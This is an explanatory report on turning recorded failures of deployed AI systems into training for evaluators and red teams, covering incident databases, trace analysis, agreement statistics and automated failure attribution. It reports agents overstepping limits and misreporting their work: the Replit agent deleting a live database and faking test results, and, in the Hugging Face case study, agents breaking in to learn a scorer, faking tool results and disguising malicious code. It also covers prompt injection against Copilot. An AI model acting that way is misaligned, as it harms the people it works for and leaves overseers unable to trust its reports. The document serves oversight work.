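# Training evaluators and red teams with recorded failures of deployed AI systems

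## Evaluators, red teams and the records of AI failures

AI systems now answer customers, write software, draft court filings and drive taxis, and they sometimes fail at each of these jobs. An evaluator is a person or model that judges whether an AI system's output or conduct is a failure. A red team is a group of people or models that deliberately tries to make an AI system fail before others suffer from the failure. Records of past failures have accumulated in public databases, reports to authorities and the logs of companies that run AI systems. Training with recorded failures means turning these records into practice material for evaluators and red teams, in the hope that they will catch more future failures.

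An evaluator has to recognise a failure that has already happened, perhaps deep in a long transcript. A red team starts with a system that is behaving well and has to invent the request, document or circumstances that will make it fail, and the failure most worth provoking is one that nobody has seen. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) pairs red teaming with field testing: red teams identify real-world failures, and field tests then show how far those failures extend in regular use. An old record gives an evaluator an example of what to look for and a red team a starting point to vary.

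### Basic terms and two rates

An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm, and a near miss is an event in which one nearly did, though usage varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses a separate word, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Under that rule, it is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

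Near misses should be useful for training because they can teach the same lesson as harmful incidents without a victim, but the records contain few of them. In an early set of labels for 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 41 are labeled "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 unclear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

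A trace is a step-by-step record of what an AI system received, produced and did. It includes tool calls, in which the model runs another program, such as a web search or a database command.

Whether training has made an evaluator any better takes two numbers to say. The hit rate is the share of real failures that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the evaluator wrongly flags. Suppose an evaluator reads 200 transcripts, of which 40 contain a failure:

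| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound cases | 24 | 136 | 160 |

The hit rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 24 out of 160, or 15%. Neither figure means much alone, because an evaluator who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. A course that only makes people more suspicious will raise both rates. The false-alarm rate also matters more as failures get rarer. If only one transcript in a hundred contained a failure, the same rates would produce 75 correct flags and 1,485 wrong ones in 10,000 transcripts, so about one flag in twenty would be correct. Red teams can't be scored this way, because nobody has a full list of the failures they could have provoked.

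### Public databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation, maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI incidents. The database's founders were inspired by reporting systems such as the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities in cybersecurity. Anyone may submit a source document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. Very few people do this work. The AI Incident Database names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the collection. The numbering had reached 1618 when Atherton (2026) reviewed the additions of May to July in *AI Incident Roundup*. The title of a talk that May, AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), gives the number of source documents behind the entries.

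An entry contains a title, a date, the names of the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, the systems involved, and a neutral description of about 500 characters, with links to press articles, court filings or official notices. The editors do not decide which of these sources is right. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an entry on a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. The description lists 24 workers as hospitalized, but an attached article reports that 54 needed treatment and one was in critical condition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) treats such uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm as unavoidable.

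*Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database is a typical case. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit's platform reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running software. It reportedly also produced fake data and test results and wrongly claimed that the database could not be restored. The entry has five press articles and a few machine-assigned labels, such as "lack of capability or robustness", but no trace of the agent's actions. An editor has linked it to a similar deletion of files by Google's Gemini CLI in the same month, which seems right, but the automatic list of similar incidents, which compares wording, includes a security robot that fell into a fountain.

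The editors' exclusions matter as much to a trainer. Atherton and McGregor tell them to exclude, as a rule, security demonstrations that hurt nobody and errors confined to testing, and they class a wrong chatbot answer that no one relied on as an issue or a product error. But much of what an evaluator has to flag is wrong answers that nobody has relied on yet. Many entries instead describe people misusing a tool that worked as its makers intended. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup, 64 concern scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual imagery, and 11 fall under agentic systems and cybersecurity. A red team looking for ways to abuse an image generator can use the first group, but an evaluator of coding agents has little to draw on. As Atherton warns, these numbers don't measure how often such things happen. The batch contains a cluster from Kosovo, for example, because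 he decided to work backwards through the local press there.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is much larger than the AIID and uses much less human labour. Software collects news articles, groups those about the same event and classifies them. The monitor's entry on the same Replit deletion, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has a summary tagged "AI generated" and a short reason for the label. The total on the OECD site in 2026 has been between 17,000 and 19,600, but this includes hazards, so it is not directly comparable with the AIID's count.

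The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AIID by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. It adds no new incidents. Its team has spot-checked the labels but has not yet completed a systematic validation, so the tracker is useful for finding candidate incidents, but its labels are not reliable evidence of why a system failed. There are also specialised collections, such as the Agent Incident Registry.

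### Reports required by law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but takes effect only on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days for reporting "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed its duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 therefore probably applies to few cases before those dates, though only the amended text can confirm this.

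Companies write these reports themselves. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form has fields for the product's identifiers and software versions, the dates on which the incident began, ended and was discovered, and the likely cause, while companies give the root cause in a final report. The forms go to authorities rather than into an open collection, so outside trainers can't count them or use them in teaching.

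### Operators' own traces

The richest records are the logs that operators' software writes automatically while a system runs. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a useful log covers how users interacted with the system, what actions an agent took, and how its task or permissions changed along the way. To understand a failure, an investigator also needs information about the organisation, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. There is no public total of these records, and operators have good reasons not to share them. Logs contain users' private data, and attackers can sometimes re-identify people even after the operator has replaced their names.

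Traces don't come labeled as failures, so a person or a program has to identify them. Operators use fast automatic filters on live traffic, slower classifiers on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These methods miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents at generative-AI cloud services, in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Evaluators trained only on what the monitors caught would learn to find what the software already finds, so user complaints look like a better place to start.

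This leaves an awkward split. Outsiders can read the public entries, which rarely contain a trace, while the traces mostly stay with operators.

### From record to test

Turning a record into training takes six steps:

1. Someone obtains the record: the trace if possible, otherwise the press reports and whatever the company has published.
2. An analyst diagnoses the failure. That means finding the deciding step, the earliest step in the trace whose correction would have prevented the failure, and naming its cause.
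3. A trainer selects which failures to teach, since there are far more than anyone can study.
4. The trainer writes the exercise. The result is a training case, a recorded failure with a task and an answer, and it works alongside a contrast case, which looks much like the failure but is sound, or differs from it in the one feature that matters.
5. The trainees practise, and learn after each attempt whether they were right.
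6. The trainer tests them on held-out failures, which nobody has used in the training. If they also do better on failures that differ from the ones they practised on, the training has produced transfer.

The Replit incident shows why the second step matters. The deciding step may have been the command that deleted the database, which is the most obvious candidate, or an error message that the agent misread twenty steps earlier and that led to everything after it. The real mistake may also have been giving the agent write access to live data at all, which may not appear in the trace. Press reports don't give enough detail to tell which it was. A trainer who has only the AIID entry can still write an exercise about the end of the incident, in which trainees see an agent's favourable test results and must decide whether to believe them. A contrast case might be an agent that deletes a scratch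 database with the owner's permission. But trainees cannot use that entry to practise spotting the moment at which the run went wrong.

### Why old failures might help, and why they might not

The main reason to expect a benefit is that people do not readily look for a kind of failure they have never met, so their tests tend to miss it. Sidhu and colleagues note that safety assessments before release, including red teaming, check for failures that somebody anticipated, while deployment adds unforeseen uses, new attacks and unplanned behaviour. Schwartz and colleagues say that fixed benchmarks may likewise hide failures that appear only in use or over time. A tester in early 2025 would probably not have thought to check for an agent that "deletes the database, then invents 4,000 users", as one press headline on Incident 1152 puts it, but anyone who has read about the incident can. A second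 reason is that failures repeat. Paeth and colleagues observe that in most incidents the same system goes on to harm different people in nearly the same way.

Future failures may not resemble the recorded ones that trainees study. Products change while keeping the same name, and Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a system from 2022 is technically the same as its 2026 namesake. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme for sorting incidents by technology, if designed before the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), would now put most incidents under "other". The public record also probably overrepresents prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, so trainees could learn to spot newsworthy failures but miss routine ones.

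This doubt seems to apply more to red teams than to evaluators. An evaluator who watches one product will see many near-repeats of its earlier failures, and recognising them is useful. A red team that only replays known failures has not done its job, and vivid examples may narrow its search. Whether studying past failures helps more than it narrows the search is an empirical question. Teachers have tried the AIID in classrooms, but no published trial seems to have taken professional evaluators or red teams through all six steps and measured what they caught afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from related groups, such as operators of automated systems and ordinary users of AI models.

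## Finding the failure in a log and naming its cause

Press reports of the Replit deletion did not show which step caused the failure. A trace would narrow the possible causes, but an analyst also needs to know what the agent's tools allowed it to do and how the developer had set the agent up.

### What the record must contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, name three kinds of record that an investigator needs:

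| Record | What it holds | A cause it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and replies, with times | Hidden instructions in a web page |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, change logs and, for severe incidents, access to the model itself | An update that changed the agent's behaviour |
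| Tool information | Each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before and after use | A database that stopped answering |

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of failures into three groups. System factors, which stay the same across uses, are the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a false web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs, and they can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website makes an error of understanding if it misses that a subscription means charging the customer every month. Ezell and colleagues stress that these cognitive labels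 describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind.

One failure can have causes in all three groups. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. If the agent sends private data to a stranger as a result, the scaffolding failed to filter the text, the text was malicious, and the agent treated it as a request from its user. Sorting the causes this way is useful mostly because different people can fix each kind.

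EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could fill in all three groups from the public notices, but only in general terms. They could not tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

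News-based databases have the same gap because their entries contain none of the three kinds of record. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries. One accident followed unexpected braking and the other followed a misread stop sign, but a coarse classification scheme could give both the same label.

Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database from limited evidence such as press reports. An annotator records what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault made it misbehave, and marks each label "known" or "potential", as Sidhu and colleagues explain. Under this scheme, a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities were attributed to "distributional bias", which roughly means skewed training data.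 That may be right, but Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records could show a more specific cause, such as faulty instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. A trainer should treat most causes that come from press reports as "potential".

An analyst who has every record may still be unable to name the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause it. Companies also don't keep records indefinitely. When Ezell and colleagues checked in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an analyst who received a complaint six weeks after a failure might find the log gone. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

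### From the log to the deciding step

Ezell and colleagues mention a support agent that gives generic advice when it can't look up a customer's order. Suppose that its log looks like this:

1. A customer asks for a refund because a parcel came two weeks late.
2. The agent queries the order database.
3. The database refuses, because it has had too many requests.
4. The agent drafts an answer from the general refund policy without trying again.
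5. It tells the customer that the order does not qualify.

The order did qualify, because the shop had promised a delivery date.

The analyst first reconstructs the timeline. The model, the scaffolding and the database may each have a separate log, and their timestamps may not match. The timeline should show what the agent could see at each point, which here doesn't include the promised date. Next, the analyst reads forward from the start and marks the first departure from what the user asked or the rules required. The agent had already given up on the order record by step 5, which looks like the mistake if the analyst reads backwards from the complaint.

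The database's refusal at step 3 came even earlier, and the failure would not have happened without it, but the refusal was not the agent's action. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only the agents' own outputs as steps. Under that convention, step 4 is the candidate for the deciding step, and the refusal is recorded as a contextual cause.

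The analyst then has to test the candidate. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, whereas *FALAT* (2026) requires that correcting the error would have prevented the failure. The stricter definition is the one that matters for training. If the agent had misspelled the customer's name at step 2 but the database had still found the account, teaching people to spot the mistake would not have saved the refund.

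The best way to test whether step 4 caused the failure is a replay. The analyst restores the situation just before step 4, makes the agent retry the database, and lets it continue. A model may act differently each time, so one replay proves little. If 18 of 20 runs with the correction end well, and only 5 of 20 without it do, step 4 mattered. If 17 of the 20 uncorrected runs also end well, the original failure was mostly due to chance. Replays need the same model version, settings and tool state, so outsiders often can't run them. The analyst then has to reason about what would have happened, and should mark the diagnosis as less certain.

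A single deciding step can hide other causes. Engineers have used fault trees for this problem since the 1960s, when Bell Laboratories developed them for a missile programme. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backwards. At an "and" gate every branch has to occur, and at an "or" gate any one is enough. For the refund, the top of the tree is an "and" gate:

- The order lookup fails, because of too many requests or an outage or a wrong order number (an "or" gate).
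- The agent answers without the order record.
- No later check stops the answer.

If the lookup fails in 2% of conversations, the agent answers anyway in half of those, and the check misses 90% of such answers, the failure occurs in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009, or nine in a thousand conversations. The 90% must be measured in conversations where the lookup failed, because a check that normally works might time out in the same rush of traffic that blocked the database. The tree also includes the missing check, which doesn't appear in any step of the trace, and a red team can use the tree's "or" gate to find other ways to cause the same failure.

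### From descriptions to categories

Before choosing a category, the analyst should write a sentence describing what happened, such as "the agent answered a refund question without the order record after the database refused one request". In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tried both short tags and sentences, and found that they needed sentences to capture actions and complicated features. Their reporters were paid online workers describing the mistakes of image models, so the finding may not carry over fully to long traces, but short tags seem to lose detail in general. The tag "tool error", for example, would leave out that the agent never tried again.

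The analyst then groups similar descriptions. The group "answers without the data after a tool fails" might include the refund case and one in which a travel agent guessed a fare when its search timed out. Cabrera and colleagues warn that a single report can't establish such a group, because many AI errors are random one-offs. Their software displays similar reports close together. The developer then forms a hypothesis, looks for more cases, and alters an image to see whether the error goes away. Whether a group is also worth teaching depends on its coverage and error ratio, both explained later.

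At this point a second reader labels the same traces without seeing the first reader's labels. Suppose that two readers go through 100 failed traces and ask of each whether it belongs in the new category:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 traces, but some of that agreement would have come about by chance. Reader A says yes 30% of the time and Reader B 25%. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say yes in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of cases and both say no in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, which makes 60% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieved:

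κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two readers label 100 traces, they might both say yes to the same 2, each say yes to 4 others alone, and both say no to the remaining 90. They then agree on 92% of the traces, but on only 2 of the 10 that either reader marked as showing the failure. Chance alone would give about 89% agreement, so kappa is only 0.29.

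When kappa is low, the readers should discuss the cases they labelled differently, rewrite the definition and label a fresh batch. Labelling the same traces again would mostly test whether they remember the discussion. A high kappa shows that two people can apply a definition consistently, but both may still be wrong about the cause.

### Shifting criteria and hindsight

Readers change their minds about what counts as a failure while they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs with a tool that helped them write automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Their study was small and qualitative, so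 it doesn't show how many labels the drift changes. With the support agent, for example, a reader may pass the first ten answers that lack an order record because the general policy happened to fit, then start failing such answers after one costs a customer a refund.

Readers discover what the definitions should be as they read the traces, so writing them all down in advance won't fix this problem. A better approach is for the first reader to revise the criteria during a first pass, then finalize them and reread the early traces before the second reader starts.

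Knowing how a case ended can also mislead reviewers. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of events and told some of them how things had turned out. Those people rated the reported outcome as more likely and judged different details to be relevant, largely without noticing the effect. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) found a similar effect among experts. They asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

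Neither study involved AI traces, but the analyst of a failed run is in much the same position. An analyst who knows that the customer lost a refund will find step 4 reckless, even though the agent may have done the same thing in a hundred other conversations and been right. One remedy is to cut the trace off before the outcome, mix it with traces of runs that ended well, and ask another reader to mark any step they would have questioned. If that reader doesn't mark step 4, it may still be the step that decided the outcome, which a replay can establish separately. But an evaluator at the time would probably have missed it, so a training case that treats it as an obvious error would be unfair.

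### Automated help

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. One approach is to have the model sort failures into ready-made categories. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for systems in which several agents work together. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), expert annotators guided the analysis of 150 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the kinds, which include "step repetition" and "premature termination". A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks.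 Cemri and colleagues had checked a labeller of this kind, based on OpenAI's o1 model, against the experts and found a kappa of 0.77.

That is a decent result for sorting, but a taxonomy may not fit systems other than those it was derived from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different principals and keep their information private. Three categories in the MAST taxonomy, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise there because the agents have no shared process. The agents also fail in ways that MAST does not cover, such as when no agent discovers that another has the needed skill.

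Finding where a run went wrong has proved harder than naming the type of failure. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande and colleagues had people mark 841 errors in 148 traces of agents doing research and programming tasks. Models had to give both the type and the location of each error, and the best one at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. The traces averaged nearly six errors each, so even a careful human would have to think about which one mattered.

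Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well models can find the deciding step in a failed run. Their benchmark, Who&When, consists of 184 failed runs in which people had labelled the responsible agent and the step. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the three strategies they tried, in which a model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the error. Halving takes only six decisions for a log of 64 steps, but one wrong decision confines the rest of the search to the wrong half. A model that is right 90% of the time at each decision would get all six right only about 53% of the time.

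These scores come from models that are now several generations old, and newer methods give the model more help. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, AgentRx has a model write rules that a correct run should obey, checks every step against them, and passes the violations to a judge. With a rule such as "never decide a refund without the order record", this check would find the support agent's mistake. *FALAT* traces which steps depended on which others, then picks a candidate step and checks the ones near it. It reports consistent gains on Who&When over two specialised methods, with three different language models. Other researchers train models for this task, which a later section covers.

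The labels have also improved. In Who&When, a human annotator judged which step was decisive, and nobody can be sure that the judgement was right. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, contains 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each one is made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails, so the decisive step is known by construction. These failures are somewhat less realistic, since an inserted error may be cleaner than a natural one, and real failed runs often contain several interacting mistakes.

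Neither benchmark measures how often an evaluator flags a sound run as a failure. Who&When contains only failed runs, and Who&When Pro contains only failures made from successful runs, so a model taking either test never has to decide whether a run failed. A good score would show only that it can find the step where the run went wrong. Finding that step also remains difficult. In October 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* still described model judges as potentially unreliable on long traces, and human labels of the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous.

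### How investigators read the Hugging Face logs

A large investigation shows what a more recent model can do with such logs and where it still goes wrong. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices reviewing the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their method in unusual detail.

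They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another in a shared software store. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). This was too much for three people to read in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

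The investigators first checked whether they were missing relevant transcripts. OpenAI had initially given them about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found 6, so the original set of transcripts had missed most of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the shared store. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of 6 more. Any analyst who works from selected logs could run the same check.

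The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They found moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. They checked their estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found most of them accurate.

They then ran twelve sweeps over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, then wrote up the findings. The humans checked what they could.

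To infer motive, the investigators had the model tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several tags per agent. The model tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and only 21 as interested in helping peers. When it had to name one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to inspect the tags closely.

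So the evidence that the scorer was the agents' main motive is weaker than 97 out of 100 suggests. The tags also rest on the agents' written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues note does not always reflect how a model reaches its decisions. But the agents' conduct also supports the scorer as the main motive. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks and worried that the scorer would reject their method, so stealing answers would have helped them less than learning how the scorer worked.

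GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One copy left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had slanted its analysis.

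The logs weren't fully trustworthy either, because agents had faked the recorded result of at least one tool call in about 7% of the transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed all of this. Telling the model what to look for helped a good deal but did not make it reliable. A later sweep aimed at tampering found 96 cases but missed the agent that had started the message board, and the sweep for agents that thought of warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

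METR also identified circumstances that encouraged the agents to cheat. Many of their tasks were impossible by the permitted route, and the shared store let supposedly isolated agents find one another. The investigation's scope did not include how training had made the agents willing to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that question, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, among those a fuller inquiry should answer. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's own report dates the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in and calls it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

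OpenAI also concedes that it missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those signs are easy to pick out in hindsight, but they would have been harder to recognise at the time if OpenAI's staff were also seeing many similar signs that turned out to be harmless.

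## Choosing which failures to teach

An operator may have hundreds of diagnosed failures, while trainees have time for only a few dozen. If the operator groups the failures and teaches the largest groups, the choice depends on counts that include only failures somebody noticed. For example, when a support agent quotes an outdated price and the customer pays it without complaint, the session is logged as a completed sale. Evaluators trained on logged failures will probably pass such sessions too, so these failures stay unrecorded and the curriculum continues to omit what its compilers missed.

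### What the records leave out

Public databases have a version of the same problem, since they lean towards prominent companies and English-language news. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents the press reports reaches the AI Incident Database.

Harms that develop slowly are also scarce in the records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single reportable event. An evaluator who reads one transcript at a time would probably miss these harms for the same reason.

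Better reporting would help, but aviation's experience suggests gaps would remain. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. It also cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said fear of blame discourages them from reporting incidents. Press attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even though such accidents became rarer.

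An operator can find some unnoticed failures by having people read a random sample of sessions that nobody complained about. If 10,000 sessions include 200 known failures, and readers find 5 more in a random 500 of the other 9,800, that suggests about 98 unnoticed failures in total. With only five cases, though, the true number could easily be half or double that.

This doesn't work if the readers have the same blind spot as everyone else. One way to check is to plant failures and see which ones they miss. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) did this with a language model that had to find flaws in medical prediction models by querying them. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest reversed effect that the researchers had planted. The three runs on each prediction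 model always agreed, so repeating the search gave no extra protection against the blind spot.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases rarely record how an agent came to fail, which is what a trainer most needs to know. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection meant to record this. Its fields include the part of the system involved, what triggered the event, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone was harmed. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, company disclosures, court records and existing databases, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Every record has a source that the curators could retrieve and a supporting quotation, although 30 rely on second-hand reports.

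Most of the records are not incidents as defined earlier, because nobody suffered harm:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

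The overall 38% is almost useless as a measure of how dangerous agents are. It would fall if researchers published another hundred demonstrations, even if agents behaved the same. Individual sources also have a large effect. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336, and none of those involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. If a trainer allotted teaching time by the number of records, the teaching would partly reflect one site's choice of tests.

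The labels are only moderately reliable. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This kind of check can catch mistakes, but a reviewer may too easily accept an existing label. For that reason, Kumar and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement such as kappa. The registry also has gaps because its sources do. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, the source doesn't include how the safeguards performed, so a trainer can learn from the registry what went wrong but seldom why nothing stopped it.

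Kumar and colleagues, who wrote the registry, also have a commercial interest. They work for Anaconda, a software company that announced in August 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt AI (Anaconda, 2026). Enkrypt AI sells security products for AI agents, and its co-founder and chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, co-wrote the registry. Anaconda therefore benefits if agents look dangerous and existing tests look incomplete. Kumar and colleagues disclose this conflict and plan a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it was not yet running when they froze the data for the paper.

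Kumar and colleagues' comparison of the registry with an existing test is still useful. InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, combines 17 tools a user might use with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. Every case is a prompt injection hidden in a tool's output. The registry distinguishes twelve "attack surfaces", or kinds of system in which a failure can arise. Kumar and colleagues used their own judgement to match InjecAgent's cases to three of them: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None of the 1,054 cases resembles the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, which include destructive commands and posts that nobody told the agent to publish.

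A curriculum drawn only from a test like InjecAgent would leave out failures like the Replit deletion. That isn't really a defect in the benchmark, which was designed to test hidden instructions. Subtracting the registry's subtotals shows that 44 of the 92 failures involved physical machines without generative AI, and in another 10 the agent did not itself take the harmful action. The remaining 38 are enough for a short course to train evaluators of language-model agents, but too few to show which kinds of failure are common.

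### Coverage and error ratio

Operators can choose more systematically because they also have records of sessions that went well. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. A failure pattern is a description shared by a group of cases in which a system fails unusually often, such as "the customer asks about a refund and the order lookup fails". Let D_w be the set of cases that the system got wrong, D_c the cases that it got right, and G all the cases that fit the pattern. Then:

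coverage = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

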